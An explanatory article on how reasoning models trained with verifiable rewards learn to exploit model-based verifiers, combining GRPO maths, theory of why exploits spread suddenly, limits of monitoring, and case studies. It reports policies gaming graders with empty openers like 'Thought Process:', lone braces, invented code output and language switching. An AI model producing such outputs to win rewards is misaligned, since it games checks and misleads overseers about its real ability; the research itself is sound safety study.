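# How reasoning models learn to exploit model-based verifiers during reinforcement learning

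## How a language model comes to check answers in reasoning training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models to reason. The model attempts problems whose answers are known, a checker compares each attempt with the known answer, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. The method spread widely after the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1, a reasoning model trained with it, in January 2025. It needs no human graders, and many researchers thought it was hard to cheat.

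The checker is often an ordinary computer program, but it can also be a second language model that reads the attempt and the known answer and decides whether they match. A language model can recognise correct answers in forms that no programmer foresaw. However, it also sometimes accepts text that is wrong or isn't an answer at all, and reinforcement learning then teaches the first model to produce more of that text. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward goes up this way without the model getting better at solving problems.

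The *policy* is the model being trained. The *verifier* determines whether an answer is correct, and so sets the reward. The *reference answer* is the known answer. A verifier can be either a program (rule-based) or a language model (model-based).

### One problem, one training step

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of rule-based and model-based verifiers, includes a trigonometry problem about two acute angles α and β, where sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10. The task is to find β, and the reference answer is π/4.

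The policy writes several responses to the same problem. The responses differ because the policy samples its words at random, but each normally contains reasoning and a final answer in a marked place, usually a box. Huang and colleagues drew eight responses per problem. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, drew sixteen for each of 32 questions at every step. Suppose three of eight responses end in π/4, one ends in 45°, three end in wrong angles, and one has only an opening brace in its box.

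A program now extracts the boxed answers, and the verifier compares each with π/4 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The reward usually doesn't depend on the reasoning above the box.

The training algorithm then turns rewards into weights. The usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to the others written for the same problem. In the notation of Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, the weight, or advantage, of response *i* is

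*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

where *R*ᵢ is its reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If a rule-based verifier accepts only the three responses that end in π/4, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48. The three accepted responses get an advantage of +1.29 each, and the five rejected ones get −0.77.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response is assigned that response's advantage. The update changes the policy's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and tokens with a negative one less probable. A clipping rule keeps the steps small. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion from its value at sampling time, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. Many recipes also penalise the policy for drifting from a reference copy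 of itself. DeepSeek-AI gave that penalty a weight of 0.001, and Huang and colleagues set it to zero. The policy then writes responses to other problems, and the cycle repeats. R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 of these cycles.

If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. The formula also includes the verifier's verdict but has no separate term for whether a response is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, concludes from this that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

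### False negatives and false positives

The rule-based verifier in the example rejected 45°, which is the same angle as π/4. Rejecting a correct answer is a *false negative*. The response received −0.77, the same as the responses with wrong angles, so the update made a sound solution slightly less likely.

Suppose we instead use a model-based verifier that recognises 45° but also accepts the lone brace. Five responses earn a reward, the mean reward rises to 0.625, and each of the five gets an advantage of +0.77. Training then reinforces the brace as strongly as a complete derivation of π/4. Accepting a wrong or empty answer is a *false positive*, and the response that gets the reward is an *accepted error*.

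The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong or empty answers of a given kind that the verifier accepts. It can vary widely between kinds: a verifier might accept one wrong number in a thousand but one lone brace in three. Whether that weakness affects training depends on the policy's *propensity* for lone braces, which is how often it writes them before reinforcement learning starts. Multiplying propensity by false-positive rate gives the *exposure*, usually stated as the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. Huang and colleagues trained on batches of 1,024 problems with eight responses each, or 8,192 responses per batch. If a policy wrote a lone brace once in 10,000 responses and the verifier accepted 30% of them, the exposure would be about 0.25, or one rewarded brace every four batches.

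False negatives harm training mostly by removing the learning signal from problems the policy has solved. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the responses that a common rule-based checker scored during training. Early on, the checker found no correct response for half of the problems, while language-model graders found none for 35%. So on about 15% of problems, the policy had succeeded at least once but received no credit in the update. These are hard problems, where a rare success is most useful for learning.

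### How much the rules miss

A rule-based verifier for mathematics extracts a string, normalizes it, and checks whether it equals the reference answer. Some verifiers do little more than match text. Others parse the formula and use a computer algebra program to check whether the two expressions are equal.

Huang and colleagues measured three widely used ones on responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a capable open reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the correct labels, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that really are correct. It came out at about 99% or better on four mathematics datasets, and between 98% and 100% on WebInstruct-Verified, which adds fields such as physics and finance. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that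 the verifier accepts, and there the results were much less comfortable:

| Recall of the rule-based verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The simplest checker rejects 22% of the correct answers on Skywork-OR1, a difficult mathematics set, and all three checkers reject between 42% and 65% on WebInstruct-Verified. Recall also falls as the model writing the answers gets stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder problems that only strong models solve, whose answers tend to have forms the rules handle badly. This is a drawback in a training signal, because training is meant to make the model stronger.

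Not all of this calls for a language model. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, fed four rule-based checkers rewritten versions of reference answers that were equivalent by construction. The checkers accepted anywhere from 53.8% to 95.2% of them, and for the default configuration of Math-Verify whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures. A full stop after the answer could be enough. Anyone can repair that with a few lines of code. But Xin generated the variants mechanically, and real responses depart from the reference in less tidy ways. When Xu and colleagues had two language models re-grade 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, both models judged 38.5% of them correct, and the commonest cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. (That percentage is a share of rejections, so it does not compare directly with the recall figures.)

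Rule-based checkers also accept a few wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted answers that were off by one, but only when the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

### Putting a language model in the loop

The case for a model-based verifier is clear outside school mathematics, where correct answers take too many forms to write a rule for each. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to train on about 230,000 questions from physics, chemistry, finance and other fields. For one question, the reference answer was 4.9 J and the policy wrote 4.9 N·m. The rules rejected this, although a joule is a newton-metre. For another, the reference was "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr" and the policy gave the same two pressures in a full sentence. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports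 the same problem with matrices, sets and piecewise functions. In 168 cases where Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, human labels agreed with o3 94% of the time. This result favours a model-based verifier, though it covers only disputed cases, and o3 is a far larger model than most trainers would run on every response.

The verifiers in these studies are often small to keep costs down. Ma and colleagues considered a frontier model such as Google's Gemini 2.0 too expensive to use as the verifier, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, general-verifier, on Gemini's verdicts. The verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the short answer extracted from the response, then writes out some reasoning followed by a verdict of true or false.

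A *generative verifier* writes text before giving its verdict. One that Huang and colleagues tested on the angle problem multiplied 45 by π/180, got π/4, and accepted the answer. A *discriminative verifier* is trained to output the verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning. The main examples in their study are the xVerify models, which have 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Both kinds of verifier take text written by the policy as input. Extraction shortens that text but doesn't ensure that it is a number or a formula, so a brace or a paragraph of nonsense can reach the verifier.

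### Why a hybrid cannot reduce false positives

Many trainers combine the two approaches. In a *hybrid verifier*, the rules check each answer first, and the language model re-examines only the answers they reject. This saves computation and helps compensate for small reasoning models' tendency to sometimes overthink simple matches. On Skywork-OR1, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model had a recall of 0.72 alone and 0.90 when combined with the Hugging Face rules, which had a recall of 0.88 by themselves. Using general-verifier as the second stage instead raised recall to 0.98.

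The price is in the logic. A hybrid accepts an answer if the rules accept it or if the model does. For any kind of wrong answer, then:

hybrid's false-positive rate = rules' rate + (1 − rules' rate) × model's rate on what the rules reject

The second term is never negative, so adding a model to the rules can leave the false-positive rate unchanged or raise it, and can never lower it. The rules' reliability offers no protection either. They reject a lone brace every time, which makes the first term zero and hands every brace to the model for a second chance. Against that kind of answer the hybrid is exactly as weak as its language model. (Requiring both stages to agree would cut false positives, but it would also throw out 45° and 4.9 N·m again, and recovering those was the reason for adding the model.)

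A hybrid verifier's overall precision can hide how often its model accepts wrong answers. Huang and colleagues found that a hybrid with general-verifier had a precision of 0.98 on Skywork-OR1, hardly below the rules alone, and they describe the design as one that preserves precision, which is nearly true for ordinary answers. But most of the accepted answers in that figure had already passed the rules. On the answers the rules had rejected, general-verifier's precision averaged 0.90 over four datasets, so about one in ten of the answers it accepted was wrong. For an untrained 7-billion-parameter R1 model, it was one in five. All of these numbers also come from a policy that was trying to solve the problems, not to fool the verifier. When Huang and colleagues trained policies against such hybrids, the results ranged from a clear gain to collapse.

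Some teams reward only the answers that rules accept, even though the rules miss many correct ones. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning from textbooks, scores answers with rules and then with a language model. Of 6,720 answers, the rules accepted 739 and the language model accepted another 1,753. If the language model's verdicts are right, the rules' recall is just under 30%. *StudyBench* still bases training rewards on the rules alone and uses the language model only for the leaderboard, because it treats the language model as less trustworthy than the rules.

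### Earlier warnings

Problems with learned rewards predate reasoning models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against small reward models that imitated a larger "gold" model. As the policies optimised the small models' scores further, the gold score rose and then fell. In December 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described using rule-based rewards wherever possible, because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and a model-based reward for questions with free-form reference answers. A month later, DeepSeek-AI dropped neural reward models from R1's reasoning tasks, saying that they are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning" and that retraining them takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. R1's training still used learned preference models for general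 conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer use risked reward hacking there too. A verifier that is given a reference answer has a narrower task than a reward model that scores quality, and a few months later Ma and colleagues presented theirs as a robust source of reward. Programs that check answers can also be exploited. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a logic checker that tested only the final labels, and the model learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them.

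### The two curves to watch

The first number a trainer sees is the *training reward*, the average reward from the verifier used in training. It rises when the policy gets better at mathematics, but also when the policy gets better at producing wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The trainer can't distinguish the two cases from the curve alone.

Telling them apart takes a second curve from an independent scorer. This can be the *oracle reward*, which is the reward the same responses would earn from a more trusted scorer with no influence on training. Huang and colleagues computed it by sampling 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and having GPT-4o grade the responses. It can also be *held-out accuracy*, which is accuracy on problems outside the training set, but if the exploited verifier also grades those problems, the test score can rise along with the reward. The *onset* of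 exploitation is the step at which accepted errors begin a lasting rise, though studies define that step differently. *Collapse* is the state in which accepted errors have replaced real attempts at the problems.

When a policy exploits the verifier, the training reward is higher than the oracle reward, and the gap widens as the policy produces more responses that the verifier wrongly accepts. A gap alone does not prove exploitation, because a rule-based verifier with poor recall also produces one. In that case the oracle reward is higher, because the verifier rejects correct answers that the oracle accepts.

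## Why rewarding accepted errors makes them spread

A policy can earn the same average reward with full derivations of π/4 or with lone braces that the verifier accepts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) mathematically analyze how training proceeds when a verifier accepts some errors. They assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response, so every response is correct, an accepted error or a rejected error.

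Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, averaged over all the problems, and let *q* be the share of accepted responses that are errors. The average training reward is simply *p*. The probability of a correct response is

correctness = *p*(1 − *q*)

and the probability of an accepted error is *pq*.

Suppose training raises *p* from 0.40 to 0.60 and *q* from 0.05 to 0.50. The reward rises by half, but correctness falls from 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 to 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, and accepted errors rise from 2% to 30% of all responses.

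### When reward rises and correctness falls

A growing share of errors doesn't lower correctness by itself. If *q* had reached only 0.20 in the example, correctness would have risen to 0.48. At *p* = 0.60, correctness falls only if *q* exceeds about 0.37.

Differentiating *p*(1 − *q*) gives the general rule. With a dot for the rate of change during training, correctness changes at the rate

(1 − *q*)*ṗ* − *pq̇*

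The term (1 − *q*)*ṗ* is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses. The term *pq̇* is the correctness lost because errors make up more of what it accepts. Correctness falls whenever *pq̇* > (1 − *q*)*ṗ*.

Moya and colleagues model training as gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Under this rule, the reward never falls, and it rises whenever the policy is changing. So there is a stretch of training over which reward rises and correctness falls if and only if the inequality holds at some moment, though correctness may recover later.

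In a small simulated task, Moya and colleagues trained the same kind of policy from different starting shares of errors among its accepted responses. With a starting share of 0.1, reward and correctness both improved. At 0.3, correctness improved for a while and then declined, and at 0.5 it declined throughout. The 0.3 case is a problem for anyone monitoring a real run, because an early check against a trusted scorer would have shown correctness improving.

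### Hack bias and leakage

The next question is what makes *q* rise. For each of the three groups of responses there is a direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to raise that group's log-probability fastest. Call these directions **c** for correct responses, **e** for accepted errors and **r** for rejected responses. Moya and colleagues show that the log-odds of an accepted response being an error, log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), change at the rate

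*p*(1 − *p*) × [ (**e** − **c**)·(**c** − **r**) + *q*‖**e** − **c**‖² ]

The share of errors grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

The term *q*‖**e** − **c**‖², which has been called the *hack bias*, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common. This creates a feedback loop in which a larger *q* strengthens the push that increases *q*. This loop assumes that the directions stay fixed, which they don't in a real network.

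The other term, (**e** − **c**)·(**c** − **r**), is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the change that separates correct responses from rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. Suppose most rejected responses ramble until they hit the length limit, while correct ones are shorter. Training then teaches the policy to write less, which also favours accepted errors that are even shorter, such as a lone brace. Leakage can also be negative. If correct responses differ from rejected ones by their careful arithmetic, learning that arithmetic moves the policy away from empty answers, and this can outweigh the hack bias.

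The simplest possible policy has one problem and three responses, one from each group. Each response has its own adjustable score, which a softmax turns into a probability. For this policy, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2*q*, so the share of errors grows only if *q* is already above one half. In this model, a rare exploit therefore becomes less likely relative to the correct answer.

That conclusion assumes there is only one correct response. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO as a competition between many ways of answering a problem, and find that training concentrates on whichever correct one was most probable at the start. An error that the verifier always accepts earns the same reward as a correct solution, so the same algebra applies to it. Suppose a policy can produce ten different correct solutions, each with a probability of 2%, and writes a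 lone brace 5% of the time. Although correct responses outnumber braces four to one, the brace is more probable than any single solution, so its probability grows faster than any of theirs, and *q* rises from 0.2. It is unclear how much real solutions compete in this way, because they share most of their wording and a network that learns one partly learns the others.

A policy can also shift towards an exploit that earns a lower reward than a correct answer. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a softmax policy with three actions. When the best action started with a probability of 5% and an inferior one with 1%, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 iterations. When those two probabilities were swapped, it first moved towards the inferior action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

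### What one accepted response is worth in GRPO

Moya and colleagues analyse the plain average reward. GRPO's comparison within each group changes how hard an accepted error pulls on the policy.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean reward of a group is its acceptance rate, which we can call *a*. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the advantage of an accepted response in a group of eight as

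√(7(1 − *a*) / (8*a*))

The accepted response exceeds the mean by 1 − *a*, and the standard deviation of the eight rewards is √(8*a*(1 − *a*)/7). (This is the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. The angle example used the other version, so its numbers are slightly larger.)

If the verifier accepts only one response in eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.47. If it accepts five, each gets about 0.72. The same brace therefore gets more than three times the advantage on a problem the policy nearly always fails as on one it usually solves. Lyu and colleagues found that, early in training, the verifiers their exploits could fool accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. These rates give advantages of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones. Exploitation spread only on the hard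 problems, although the two sets also came from different sources.

Rejections count too. A rejected response gets −√(7*a* / (8(1 − *a*))), which is −0.35 when the verifier accepts one in eight and −1.21 when it accepts five. Now take a pattern, such as the lone brace, that the verifier accepts with frequency *f*. Averaging over its acceptances and rejections, its advantage is proportional to

*f*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *f*)*a* = *f* − *a*

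So a pattern gains only if the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the average response in the group. A brace that passes 30% of the time gains on problems where the group average is 20% and loses on problems where it is 65%. (The formula treats *a* as given. In a real group the pattern's own reward is part of the average.)

The same rule applies after an exploit has spread. As braces make up more of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches the rate for braces, and Lyu and colleagues point out that only a response the verifier accepts more often than braces can then spread. Correct solutions would usually qualify. If the verifier accepts 60% of braces and 95% of correct solutions, a correct solution still earns a positive advantage, but only if the policy still writes one. If the verifier accepts every brace, a group of eight braces produces no update that could lead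 the policy back to correct solutions.

### Why the exploit looks sudden

A policy can train for hundreds of steps with no visible sign of an exploit and then use the exploit in almost every response. The equations show how this can happen even when the verifier and the algorithm stay the same.

Let *x* be the probability of the exploit, and give the exploit and everything else one softmax score each. In the model of Rad and colleagues, *x* grows at the rate

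*ẋ* = *ηg* *x*²(1 − *x*)²

where *η* is the learning rate and *g* is the difference between the exploit's average advantage and that of the other responses. For small *x* this is close to *ηgx*². One factor of *x* is there because the policy must write the exploit before the verifier can reward it. The other comes from the softmax, where raising a score by a fixed amount multiplies a small probability by a fixed ratio, and a fixed ratio of very little is very little.

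Solving the approximate equation shows that 1/*x* falls at a constant rate. If the exploit starts at *x*₀, the wait before it takes over is about

1 / (*ηgx*₀)

Halving an error's starting probability doubles the wait before it spreads. The table shows solutions to the full equation with *ηg* set to 2 per step, a value chosen only to give convenient run lengths.

| Starting probability | Step at 1% | Step at 10% | Step at 50% | Step at 90% |
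|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 202 | 249 | 256 | 262 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 452 | 500 | 506 | 513 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,955 | 5,002 | 5,009 | 5,015 |

An exploit that starts in 0.1% of responses takes half of the time before its rapid rise to reach 0.2%, a change too small to notice in a few hundred sampled responses. The rise from 10% to 90% then takes 13 steps, however rare the exploit was at the start. An experiment that stopped at step 300 would have appeared free of the exploit, which would have been in about 0.25% of responses.

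This illustration makes strong assumptions. It treats one problem in isolation, gives the exploit a score that it shares with nothing else, holds *g* constant, and replaces random sampling with averages. A constant *g* is reasonable for a rare exploit in groups of eight, because a lone accepted response can't receive more than 2.47. With very large groups and no other accepted responses, *g* would be larger for rarer exploits, and the wait would scale as one over the square root of *x*₀. Rad and colleagues also analyse a variant that penalises each update for moving far from the current policy. In that variant, *x* grows at a rate proportional to *x* instead of *x*². This is ordinary exponential growth, so making the exploit ten times rarer adds a fixed delay instead of multiplying the wait by ten.

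Chance also affects when an exploit begins to spread. At 256 responses per step, a policy that writes an exploit once in 10,000 responses produces one about every 39 steps on average, so two otherwise identical runs could start drifting toward the exploit at quite different times. If the probability is exactly zero, the exploit never spreads, because it is never sampled and so never rewarded.

Experiments support the scaling in one setting but give reason not to rely on it elsewhere. Lyu and colleagues found that the training step at onset was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure, which also counts how often the verifier accepts the pattern. *SimHack* (2026), a study of predicting onset before training, found that a higher initial rate of hacking did not necessarily lead to earlier onset, and that the same starting policy could have very different onset times under different training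 recipes. The formula allows for this because the recipe affects both *η* and *g*, but the starting rate alone isn't enough to predict onset.

### Random noise and systematic errors

Several studies have concluded that reinforcement learning tolerates a poor verifier rather well. Most of them modelled its errors as coin flips.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the verifier. In their main experiment, they inverted all the test results for a group of responses together with a fixed probability (the noise level), making a new random draw each time a problem came up. They then scored the policy on 90 held-out problems with the uncorrupted tests. Up to 20% noise, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the clean baseline of 0.890. It was 2.0 points lower at 30% and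 dropped substantially at 40% and above. Because there were so few problems and runs, the 95% interval at 20% noise includes a loss of 2.9 points.

The reason is simple. Inverting every reward in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *ε*, the expected advantage is

(1 − *ε*)*A* − *εA* = (1 − 2*ε*)*A*

At 20% noise, the policy receives on average 60% of the correct signal, which still points in the right direction. In the few runs that tested it, corrupting individual responses did more damage than corrupting whole groups, because individual flips scramble the ranking within a group. At 10% noise, the best score averaged 0.864 with individual corruption and 0.891 with group corruption.

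Rad and colleagues summarise random noise with Youden's index, *J*, the share of correct responses the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. In their model, a positive *J* slows learning but leads to the same end point, and a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed to get there. When *J* is zero, the policy drifts aimlessly, and when *J* is negative, the policy gets worse.

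All of this assumes that the policy cannot influence the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error whose probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and *systematic* error as error that depends on what the response contains. The false-positive rate stays constant during training under random noise, but it can rise under systematic error because the policy can learn to write whatever triggers the error.

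An average computed before training can therefore greatly overstate how well a verifier will perform during training. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, for an excellent *J* of 0.90. If the only wrong responses it accepts are lone braces, and it accepts every one of them, then *J* for correct responses and braces alone is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. As braces replace other wrong answers, the overall *J* falls from 0.90 towards −0.05.

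To compare the effects of different checker errors, Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly, and added one kind of error at a time to the checker. Random false positives or false negatives, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly delayed learning. Rejecting every correct answer written in English also only delayed learning. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

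Systematic false positives had quite different results. When the checker accepted any answer close to the true one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled because almost every response earned the same reward. Training also plateaued when the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", but it collapsed when the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the clean checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

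The outcome depended on what the policy wrote along with the rewarded word. A policy that opened with "Certainly!" could still do the sum correctly, but the policy rewarded for "python" learned to write code and then make up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing a pattern would earn from a perfect verifier. Common patterns with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one tended to produce a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage died out. That last result is encouraging, but the tasks were easy enough that clean training took the models from about 20% accuracy to 90%, so correct answers soon earned plenty of reward. On problems that the policy almost never solves, an exploit faces much less competition from correct answers.

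The size of the error poorly predicted the damage to training. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer, training went worse than when they accepted them on both sides, even though half the range of wrong answers earned a reward. The one-sided reward seems to have taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

A systematic error spreads only if the policy can learn to trigger it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined false positives already present in a deployed set of programming tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, these false positives inflated the training reward by about eight points but left held-out accuracy almost unchanged, and they didn't grow over 800 steps.

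Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled noise doesn't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. They also did single runs with language models as verifiers. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the score peaked at 0.871, close to the clean baseline. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704, then declined while the verifier's reward kept rising. This pattern is consistent with exploitation, but the runs don't establish how the decline happened.

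There is still no full theory of exploitable errors under GRPO's group-relative updates, the case that matters most here. Gupta and Joshi note that the analysis of random errors has not been extended to this case. Moya and colleagues analyse exploitable errors, but without the group normalisation.

### The limits of the training record

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee detecting an exploit from the training record alone, even when that record includes every problem, response, verdict, probability and gradient, along with the policy's parameters.

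Two training runs with the same verifier, starting policy and random numbers produce identical records, even if every accepted response is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. At every step, the problem, response, verdict and policy update are the same in both runs. Any alarm computed from these records therefore goes off in both runs or in neither, so its detection rate when there are errors equals its false-alarm rate when there are none.

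Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. Any labelling of the accepted responses as correct or wrong can be swapped, so that π/4 becomes wrong and the brace becomes right, and the record stays the same because the verifier accepts both answers. A monitor's conclusion about a given response is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so under at least one of them the monitor errs with a probability of at least one half.

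The swap also rules out selective control, defined as reducing accepted errors without reducing correct responses. A controller that uses only the record must apply the same correction under both labellings, and a correction that reduces only accepted errors under one labelling reduces only correct responses under the other.

This result also applies when training penalises the policy for drifting from a reference policy. The penalty limits the damage, because if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, is at most *K*, the probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference policy's by at most √(*K*/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to ten percentage points. But the penalty limits only the distance between the policies, so the policy can still move towards errors as far as that limit allows.

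A person can see that the swapped labelling is absurd because they know a brace is not an angle, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, but a monitor can still work on a particular task if someone gives it information about what a correct answer looks like. A rule that rejects empty answers provides such information, and so does a trusted second scorer. Moya and colleagues propose using correctness labels from audits of some accepted responses.

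Their other results, on when errors grow, depend more on the idealised setting. The analysis assumes a fixed verifier, so it doesn't cover runs in which teams retrain or patch the verifier, or generative verifiers that sample their reasoning and may accept a brace once and reject it the next time. It also assumes a fixed mix of problems, while many trainers change the mix as the policy improves. It models training as gradient flow, which leaves out sampling noise, finite steps, clipping and adaptive optimisers. The growth condition describes one moment, so a share of errors that is rising now may stop rising later. Because *p* and *q* are averages over problems, correctness can fall on some problems while the average improves.

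Assuming no false negatives (correct responses that the verifier rejects) removes another source of confusion. Without this assumption, the reward from a rule-based verifier can rise just because the policy learns to write π/4 instead of 45°, even though correctness hasn't changed and no errors are accepted. Total correctness can also fall while accepted errors are falling, if rejected correct solutions decrease faster than accepted correct solutions increase. The impossibility results still hold without the assumption, because more labellings fit the same record if a rejected response might also be correct.

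## Collapses that researchers met by accident

No alarm based on the training record alone is guaranteed to catch an exploited verifier, but an odd training curve can prompt someone to read the responses. In the following cases, researchers came across reward hacking while training models for other purposes, with verifiers they expected to work. Their runs have few controls, but nobody planted the flaws in the verifiers.

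### A policy that stopped after the opening line

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy, Alibaba's pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection of questions and answers from the web. The verifier was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model about ten times the policy's size. It read the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, then replied YES or NO. The training algorithm was REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, with normalised rewards. The policy went through the questions once and wrote four responses to each, a total of 120,000.

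The curves for response length and Kullback–Leibler divergence both looked wrong. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, although they could run to 1,024. The surge in divergence showed that the policy had moved far from the starting model.

After training, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy 5,000 other questions from the same collection. The policy answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:". Another 3% of the responses were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the rest were variants of that sentence. The verifier judged about 90% of these empty responses correct.

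This exploit is easy to find because ordinary solutions often begin with such a line, so the policy only has to stop early. If the verifier was as lenient during training as it was afterwards, openers passed about 90% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model's real attempts at such varied questions probably passed less often, so training would have favoured the openers. The recipe penalised divergence from the starting model with a weight of 0.01, ten times the weight used to train R1, but this didn't prevent the collapse.

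To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues submitted openers and bare punctuation as answers to a range of verifiers, many of which accepted them. It is less clear why a large model would accept such answers. The researchers hypothesize that it solves the question itself and compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this, and removing the question from the prompt eliminated nearly all of the 72-billion-parameter verifier's false positives on mathematics.

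Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why this run collapsed. Zhao and colleagues plot another run in which length and divergence stayed normal, but they don't say what was different about it. Their curves also don't show the share of openers at each step, so the onset is unknown.

### A held-out test with the same grader

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) was looking for a mix of rewards that would teach a model to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at mathematics or ordinary question answering. The 16 GRPO runs covered four base models and four reward mixes. One mix consisted entirely of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer, using the grading prompt from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. GPT-4o also graded SimpleQA itself, which was held out from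 training.

Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked ordinary. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Judged accuracy on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to 95% over the same period. The growth equation for a rare exploit predicts this shape, although other processes could produce it too.

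Su suspected an exploit and checked whether each response contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 47 responses (31.3%) correct, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer, so about 40 of the accepted responses lacked it. (Su's opening summary gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted responses, but the results table gives it as a share of all responses.) The untrained model scored 8.0% on the same check, so there is no sign that training taught the policy any of these facts. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted 50.7% of the responses, and 16.0% contained the reference answer.

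Paraphrases that string matching misses can't explain much of the gap, because string matching flagged only one or two accepted responses for each of the three other models in Su's SimpleQA table. It's harder to explain why the training curve reached 95% while the fixed sample gave 31.3%. Su calls the sample a cleaner snapshot but doesn't explain the difference, so the size of the exploit at its peak is uncertain.

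Because GPT-4o graded both sets of questions, the held-out result appeared to be the experiment's best evidence of progress. It aroused suspicion because the score jumped so far and so suddenly. A gradual rise from 5% to 12% by the same means might well have passed for a real improvement.

GPT-4o's mistakes were systematic. When Su had it grade the same SimpleQA responses five times, the scores ranged only from 32.0% to 34.0%. Across the two tests, it gave 95% to 97% of responses the same grade every time.

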